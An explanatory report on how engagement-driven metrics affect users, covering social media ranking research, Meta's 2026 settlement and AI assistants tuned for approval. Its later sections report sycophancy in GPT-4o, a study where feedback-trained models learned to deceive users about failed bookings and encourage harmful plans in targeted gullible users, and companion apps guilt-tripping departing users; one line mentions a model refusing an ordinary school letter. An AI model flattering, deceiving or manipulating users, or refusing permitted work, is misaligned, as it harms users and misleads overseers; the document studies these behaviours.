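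Suppose var *V* = 1, var *H* = 4 and *c* = 0.5. The designs then differ more in pull than in value, and a unit of pull does half as much harm as a unit of value does good. A design that scores 5 has, on average, 1 unit of value and 4 units of pull. The pull does 2 units of harm, so the design leaves the user 1 unit worse off than the average design would. Each extra point of score lowers expected welfare by 0.2.

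Under these assumptions, testing more designs and choosing the highest-scoring one does more harm. The highest-scoring of 10 designs scores about 3.4 on average, with an expected welfare of −0.7. The highest-scoring of 100 scores about 5.6, with an expected welfare of −1.1. A company that picked a design at random would do better, with an expected welfare of zero. If it could pick the most valuable of the 100, expected welfare would be about +2.5.

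The result changes sign when *c* is smaller than var *V*/var *H*, which is 0.25 here. If the designs differed equally in value and pull, so that both variances were 1, each extra point of score would raise expected welfare by 0.25, and the company would be right to pick the top-scoring design. The calculation is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure often stops being one when people make it a target. It also shows that the law does little damage when the options differ mainly in what matters.

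The numbers are invented, and the assumptions leave out a lot. Value and pull may not be independent, since a pleasant agent may be both more useful and harder to put down. With a correlation of 0.5, each extra point leaves the user only about 0.07 worse off. The bell curves also rule out rare breakthroughs. If a few designs were enormously more useful than the rest, and none had pull on that scale, the very highest scores would come mostly from value. Each unit of pull is also unlikely to do the same harm, because ten wasted minutes matter little but three wasted hours may make someone lose sleep. The calculation also assumes that the company watches a single score and that unhappy users never leave, whereas real companies also count complaints and cancellations.

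### Where the market can protect users

Companies can measure whether people still use a product months later, and this long-term retention probably tracks value better than clicks or minutes do. Kleinberg and colleagues' model may explain why: users decide on impulse whether to take one more item, but they decide whether to come back after reflection. Retention works best as a measure for frequent tasks whose results arrive before the next decision, such as grocery orders and inbox sorting. A family whose agent orders the wrong milk four weeks in a row will stop using it for groceries. Retention is much less useful for a mortgage or a lease, where a mistake may take years to appear and the user has nothing similar to compare it with. It can also mislead when a notification brings people back before they have thought about it, or when they stay only because leaving is too much trouble.

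Errands have another advantage over social media: users can check many of the results. When they have specified exactly what they want, they can see that the flight is on the right day or that the table is for four people. It is harder to check a request like "Find me the best kettle." Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, explains that Walmart decides which of its products Muse gets to choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. The buyer can confirm that the kettle boils water, but not that Muse had the best one on its list. A user who asks for the cheapest flight can check the result by searching again, but that takes the time the agent was meant to save.

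Unhappy users can also switch to a rival. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that people in Britain can already choose between Muse and dots. Competition should give every company a reason to fix faults that users notice, such as slow bookings, intrusive messages and leaked conversations. It works less well against faults they don't notice, so it protects users best on tasks where they can already judge the results. If people pick the agent with the most pull, competition could even make things worse, because more companies would be testing more designs. In the calculation above, the winner of 100 designs was worse for users than the winner of 10.

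### Is it paternalistic to doubt people's choices?

Zuckerberg would probably object that this reasoning is condescending. In Meta's essay he denies that anyone can define the best life objectively, and he concludes that each person should decide what matters to them. Someone who eats a bowl of crisps may simply like crisps. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real wishes are the ones they hold on reflection, but reflection can mislead too. Someone asked how they would like to spend the evening may say they want to read history because it sounds impressive, then watch a comedy and have a better time. A company that enforced its users' considered preferences would first have to guess what those were, and the guess might reflect its own staff's tastes. That can be irritating for users, as it was when a model wouldn't help with a school's letter about standardised testing.

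The objection is strongest for matters of taste and for lawful choices that an adult understands, such as what to cook, which hobby to take up or whether to spend an evening chatting with the agent. An agent that refused to help with these choices or nagged users about them would be a worse product, and users would be right to leave it.

It is weaker when the user has already told the agent what they want. Suppose someone asks an agent for help saving money, then looks for something to buy every evening. The agent can see that the two requests conflict without having to decide what makes a good life. It can ask which should take priority, offer a spending limit and let the user lift the limit later. Ignoring the conflict isn't neutral. A company that tunes its agent to increase purchases in effect favors the user's impulse to buy over their plan to save.

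The objection hardly applies when the user lacks information. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against paternalism, John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A personal agent nearly always has time to warn the user. Before it asks the user to approve hotel B, it can mention hotel A, and the user remains free to book either.

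## What did engagement-driven social media do to its users?

Social media ranked by engagement has probably made its adult users slightly less happy on average, and it has shown them angrier political posts than they wanted. When researchers paid Americans to stay off Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, their reported mood improved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects on some people may be much larger than that average, and the biggest experiments left out children, whose mental health is the main issue in the lawsuits. This record matters here because Meta runs both products and now asks people to trust it with a personal agent.

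### How a feed chooses posts

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nearly all platforms rank posts mainly by how likely a person is to engage with them, because platforms get feedback on every post that person sees. A platform may also want contented users who come back for years, but that goal doesn't help it decide which of 500 posts to show someone at a given moment.

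The software first collects the posts it could show. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that this particular person will like each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

Score = P(like) × weight of a like + P(comment) × weight of a comment + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top of the feed. Companies have often discovered which kinds of posts their weights push up the feed only after using them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and video makers responded with clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised. YouTube then switched to ranking videos by how long people were likely to watch.

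### A measure meant to improve wellbeing

Facebook tried to choose a better target in 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran its News Feed, said the company had been "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent on it and undervaluing their meaningful interactions with one another. Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in activity. In late 2017 its users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. Metz uses these documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* to reconstruct what happened next.

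In little more than a month, Facebook designed a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and settled on these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
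| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five words or more. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

With these weights, a 1 per cent chance of a long comment counts for as much as a 30 per cent chance of a like. Suppose a user has a 25 per cent chance of liking a friend's baby photo, and an article about gun control has a 1 per cent chance of provoking them into writing a paragraph. The photo scores 0.25 and the article scores 0.3, so the article goes first. A long comment gets the same 30 points whether it is congratulations or an insult. The discount for strangers would have put the photo first, but it didn't help when friends or relatives were quarrelling.

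Facebook also based the weights partly on experiments in which some people's posts received extra likes or comments. Its analysts used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write, so the "meaningful" measure partly tracked what encouraged people to post. A plain reshare counted five times as much as a like, even though many people in the survey had said they didn't much value having their posts reshared.

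The change worked by the company's usual measures, as interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed all rose during 2018. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The researcher then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites, and warned that some publishers would exploit it at their readers' expense. A 2019 internal report, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had boosted articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Machine Learning Times) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

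Political parties also adapted. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the data on clicks, because party staff have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and nobody could observe the same campaign under the old ranking. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change as an attempt to encourage conversation with friends and family. A spokeswoman told Metz that it had not been a "sea change", since earlier rankings also counted likes and comments, and that Facebook had tested several versions first.

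Facebook eventually corrected the weights, cutting the angry emoji to 1.5 points. In September 2020 it told staff that the emoji would soon be worth nothing. A planning document from that July shows that the team had considered 0.5 instead and had asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's documents can't separate the effect of the ranking from people's own tastes, because someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts in any order. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found a way to separate the two on Twitter, before it became X.

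In a February 2023 study, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also a little happier. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 SD, but when the tweets were about politics, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 SD. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the algorithm was raising engagement with political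 tweets that users said they would rather not see.

When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

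The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues themselves cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that measured the effect of ranking for up to three months and found no significant change in how people felt about the other party.

### Paying people to leave

The best evidence on happiness comes from experiments that randomly assign some people to stop using a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among the 61 per cent who wanted less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group. More than 90 per cent of the paid group complied.

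Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing, measured by questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports its effects on the mood of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because both groups were asked to deactivate, people were less likely to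 report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain. It would be statistically significant if it were the only outcome tested (p = 0.016), but it missed the researchers' threshold after correction for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test (p = 0.14).

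The researchers offer several comparisons. They involve different groups and partly different questions, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Comparison | Difference in wellbeing or mood (SD) |
|---|---|
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 |
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 |
| Decline among young people, 2008–2022 | 0.37 |
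| Republicans above Democrats in the 2020 sample | 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to a score higher than about 52 per cent of it.

The two experiments measured somewhat different things. In 2020 the researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that people spent most of the time they saved by staying off Facebook, and all of the time they saved by staying off Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, including other social media. We can infer little from it about what would happen to someone who spent those hours outdoors.

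### Habit and self-control

Several weeks after the 2018 experiment ended, participants who had left Facebook reported using its app 22 per cent less than the others. About 80 per cent agreed that the break had been good for them. This fits the model of impulsive scrolling described earlier, in which people view one more item than they want, though people may also have simply learned what life without Facebook was like.

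*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, tested habit more directly. The economists paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media, and those users kept using it less after the payments stopped. They gave others a tool for setting their own daily limits. Many used it, and it reduced the time they spent on their phones. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such a tool. The economists concluded that self-control problems account for a substantial part of social media use.

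Yet people also put a high price on Facebook. In a 2018 experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. Going a month without it lowered the price people asked to stay off for another month by at most 14 per cent. Either these people were wrong about what was good for them, or Facebook gives them things that questions about happiness and anxiety don't capture, such as news of a cousin's wedding or a buyer for an old sofa. The experiment doesn't settle which measure should count for more.

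### When everyone else is on it

Experiments that remove one person from a platform can't show what the platform does to a whole community. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) examined this using Facebook's first years, when it opened to American colleges in stages. Students' mental health got worse at colleges that had just received Facebook, relative to colleges that were still waiting. The researchers think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their classmates.

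Allcott and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that Facebook had no news feed when it reached those colleges in 2004 and 2005. A ranking algorithm therefore didn't cause the harm to students. A company could replace engagement with a perfect measure of what each reader values, and people could still feel left out when they see their classmates' parties.

A community can also keep using a product that most of its members would be happier without. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram while everyone else stayed, and then how much they would value having the other students leave too. On average, students wanted money to leave by themselves but would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included.

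An invented example shows how both answers can make sense. Suppose Instagram costs each student $10 a month in lost time and worry, but being the only one not on it costs $50 a month in missed invitations. A student who leaves alone is $40 worse off, so she stays. If all 200 students in her year left together, each would gain $10. Instead, they all freely choose Instagram and together lose $2,000 a month. This can't happen in the model of impulsive scrolling, where a person who forecasts correctly and chooses a product is always at least as well off as she would be without it.

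### The case for doubt

Some researchers think the harm is so small that public alarm about it is out of proportion. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed large surveys of British and American teenagers. Earlier researchers had got conflicting results from such surveys because they chose different questions and statistical adjustments, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in every way they considered defensible. Heavier use of digital technology was associated with lower wellbeing, but the link was tiny, about the same size as the link between eating potatoes and lower wellbeing.

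Researchers usually express such a link as the share of the variation in wellbeing that it explains, which is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.05 explains only 0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent. The same correlation also means that someone whose use is one standard deviation (SD) above average scores about 0.05 SD below average on wellbeing, which is close to what the 2020 experiments found. The two camps disagree less about the size of the average effect than about how much it matters.

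Correlations are a poor guide to cause, since unhappy people may use their phones more often. In the 2018 experiment, the true effect of Facebook was far smaller than the usual correlational methods would have suggested. In the 2020 data, those methods were wrong in unpredictable directions.

After a post on X called the 2020 results "shocking", the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that they contained little evidence of harm. That is a fair reading of the average effect. Reason also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta. The academic co-authors were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

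An average improvement of 0.06 SD could come from one person in 20 improving by 1.2 SD, enough to change that person's life, while the other 19 don't change. The experiments can't settle whether the benefit is that uneven, but the benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25. The researchers hadn't specified these comparisons in advance, so the findings need repeating. The sample also excluded people under 18 and those who wouldn't leave for $25 a week, perhaps the most attached users.

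None of this supports blaming Facebook or Instagram for most of the decline in young people's mental health since 2008. It also doesn't show that they are blameless, because an adult who takes five weeks off during an election is in a very different situation from a child who has had the app since age 12.

### The courts and the settlement

In October 2023, a large group of American states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed features that drove children and teenagers to use Instagram and Facebook compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. New Mexico brought its own case, which it won at trial earlier in 2026. The states' joint trial began in California on 18 August, and Meta settled a week later. The court entered the agreement as a binding judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram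 after two hours a day* (2026).

The settlement covers 48 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Florida stayed out because its attorney general considered the terms too weak. Meta (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, of which some $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying matching sums. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives a total of up to $17 billion and doesn't list Texas among the participants.

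Under-18s in those places get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either. If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

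These terms limit teenagers' time on the apps more than they limit how the apps rank posts. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and parents can require it, but the personalised feed remains the default.

The settlement ended this trial before a verdict, so it doesn't establish that Meta harmed anyone. A company may pay to avoid a worse result, years of appeals or more of its internal documents being read aloud in court. The states also gave up the chance of winning more. But the size of the payment suggests that Meta saw a serious risk of losing. Veiga reports that a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement cut Meta's third-quarter earnings from $7.40 a share to $3.83. Spread over ten years, though, the $12.7 billion that doesn't depend on other companies comes to $1.27 billion a year, less than Meta earned from two days of advertising that quarter.

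The agreement may improve the evidence more than a verdict would have. It sets up an independent research foundation, and Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. If Meta applies the new limits only where it has to, researchers could also compare teenagers in the 48 states with those in Florida and New Mexico, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

### What Meta still counts

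Meta still ties its revenue to engagement, as its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors four weeks before the settlement. She said time spent on Instagram had grown by more than 10 per cent in a year, and time spent watching video on Facebook by 9 per cent. She credited better recommendations for much of this growth. The largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of sessions by 0.15 per cent. She described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators" that people were seeing content that suited them.

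They may well be, for many people. But in 2018 Mosseri said that Facebook overvalued time spent on it, and the reshare was one of the signals that rewarded provocative posts. Meta also has new tools that could serve users better. Instagram now lets people describe in ordinary words what they want to see, and Zuckerberg says language models will help the feed reflect people's goals as well as their interests. He also looks forward to a "nearly infinite universe" of AI-generated posts made for each person, which would remove one of the few natural limits on a feed, how much other people post.

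### From feeds to agents

A personal agent like Muse should spare its users some of this harm. Users don't collect likes or see a classmate's party through it, so it leaves little room for the comparisons that seem to have hurt college students in 2004. Errands such as ordering groceries give political parties no way to go viral, and most errands end, whereas a feed always has another post. Chat and Muse's unprompted suggestions have no natural end, so they are more like a feed.

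Other lessons apply to agents almost unchanged. A company that runs an agent still has to choose what to measure, and Meta's experience in 2018 suggests that surveying users and giving the metric a well-meant name aren't enough to make it a good one. If Meta scored Muse on "meaningful help", with 1 point for answering a question and 30 for completing a purchase, the agent that sold the most would score best. Sellers would adapt, as publishers and political parties did, and fill their pages with whatever made agents choose them.

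People could also form a habit of relying on an agent, though they might be less aware of it. People who check a feed in every spare minute know they are doing it, but someone who hands over one more decision to an agent each week may notice only when they have to plan a trip without it.

Meta is very good at running experiments and could use that skill to benefit its users. To detect a 0.15 per cent rise in sessions, it would need roughly 7 million people in each of two groups, assuming the standard deviation of sessions per person is about equal to the mean. Detecting a change in mood of 0.06 SD, the effect of leaving Facebook, takes only about 4,400 people in each group. One new feature in Muse would surely affect mood less than leaving a whole platform. If its effect were a tenth as large, Meta would need about 440,000 people in each group to answer a short survey. That is a large survey,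 but Muse has more than 10 million accounts.

Even the collective trap could return with AI agents, although their users aren't performing for an audience. If most diners' agents book tables the second they become available, anyone who still phones the restaurant will find it full. People might then adopt an agent because everyone else has one, even if they would have preferred that nobody did.

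## What happens when an assistant is tuned to please people or keep them talking?

An assistant tuned for approval tends toward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Users tend to like this. OpenAI released a clearly sycophantic model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Some newer models flatter very rarely, so training on feedback doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. But most models that researchers have tested become more sycophantic when they have more information about the user, and a personal agent needs a lot of that information.

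### From a thumbs-up to a new model

In preference training, the model that predicts people's ratings is called the reward model. It gives each answer a score, and developers adjust it until the scores fit real ratings, such as people's choices between two answers. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the usual formula is:

Chance that a person prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

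If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50 per cent. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. The language model then writes several answers to each of many questions, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Tuning an assistant to please people can turn their slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency to flatter. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, which corresponds to a difference in reward, *d*, of about 0.2. Developers normally apply a penalty, of strength *β*, to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Full training under that penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(*d*/*β*). If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that flattered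 half the time before training does so 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

Real ratings of models' answers favour agreement, but to different degrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), written for Meta Superintelligence Labs, examined three large collections of ratings. In ratings Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

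Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right, but the cases where the user was wrong are worrying. On moral and personal claims that a grading model classified as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by choosing different raters and changing what it asks them to judge.

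Companies also use AI models as raters and give them written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such instructions for 20 attractive values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model using these instructions and another using instructions to reward the opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original instructions and 36.9 per cent with the opposite ones. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it; values chosen at random had effects in both directions. But the difference appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. One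 set of instructions included rewarding answers that treat the user "as the authority on their own situation", which is close to Meta's stated aim for its agents.

At every stage of tuning, what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. People rate advice before they have acted on it. The reward model may learn that agreement earns approval, and then reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Training pushes the assistant toward whatever answers score best, and the A/B test used to choose which version to release may again measure only approval.

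### GPT-4o in April 2025

All of this happened at OpenAI with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail. The company began releasing an update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

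One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and the result depends on how much weight each gets. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for more than a third of the total score, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even though the candid one scores higher on the main signal.

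The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. These A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve, and the result was less independent than it seemed.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because the metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote.

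The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users adjust the assistant's personality. In the longer account, on 2 May, it also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users try new versions early, and hold back a model that behaved badly even if its A/B results were good.

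The last of these promises is the most useful because it lets a person's judgment overrule the score. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes their side.

OpenAI caught this problem quickly, partly because the flattery was crude and reached everyone at once. A model that flattered only a few people would have been much harder to catch.

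### When only a few users are easy to fool

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce such a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations were therapy-style chats, booking requests, questions about whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

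Within a few rounds, the model learned to do whatever earned approval. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political views. When these users were undecided about something harmful, it left out the risks.

The booking conversations are the closest to a personal agent's work. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the conversation. A traveller who checked an audit trail like the one in Muse would discover it sooner.

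The researchers then tested a more realistic version of the therapy-style setting, in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them from the context and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

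Average approval ratings would hide this behaviour or even make it look like an improvement. If approval among the 2 per cent rose from 50 to 100 per cent and everyone else's stayed the same, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the harmful version would win an A/B test. Of Muse's 10 million accounts, 2 per cent is 200,000. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the behaviour either, since the model trained with 2 per cent of such users scored about the same as the original.

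Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying but steered more people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These results don't show how often real assistants behave this way. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic. They used small models (the largest had 27 billion parameters) and conversations of one or two turns. No real person took part, because testing such training on the public would be costly and probably unethical. Williams and colleagues point instead to research by Wen and others, who found that training on people's judgments can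 teach a model to mislead them about factual and coding answers. The simulation does show that a model can learn to target certain users without anyone intending it, as long as those users give unwise ratings and the model can tell them apart from others.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Researchers have tested the effects of sycophancy on people, though they chose milder situations for ethical reasons. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to their 2025 preprint. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

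One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47 per cent of the time.

The 47 per cent is a share of only the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, and a typical model gave such an answer to only about a fifth of the harmful statements. The researchers also tried various ways of counting the other answers, and say the models still endorsed far more than people did.

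The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

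In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged the poster to be wrong, and the effects were larger. People trusted the advice less when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a person, but the effects were just as large.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of everything the person had done, so part of the difference may come from people giving in to criticism. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. The real quarrels were also ambiguous by design, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured people's intentions minutes after the chat, so the experiments can't show whether anyone lost a friend.

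Even so, the result is a problem for a company that relies on ratings. The approving chatbot would beat the disapproving one in an A/B test on quality, trust or intended return visits. The test would leave out the opinion of the friend waiting for an apology, who may not even be a user.

### "Before you go"

A company can also tune a chatbot to keep people talking. Companion apps are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended every conversation with a farewell.

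On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies tried to keep the user there through guilt, curiosity or pressure. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, did this in none of its 200 replies, which shows that a company can avoid it. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies planned this behaviour. Users created many of their characters, and a clingy character may simply be acting as it would in a romance novel.

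The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (The neutral goodbye had slightly different wording in the two experiments.)

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Messages the user then sent, on average | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
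|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Those who got the "one more thing" message stayed out of curiosity, some of the others stayed to object, and many were being polite. In about three quarters of the continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

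The table shows that begging and grabbing made people want to quit, so a company that watched its cancellations would probably drop them. It would have reason to keep the curiosity hook, which produced the most extra messages without measurably increasing people's wish to quit, complain or see the company sued. Competition and reputation therefore give users little protection against it.

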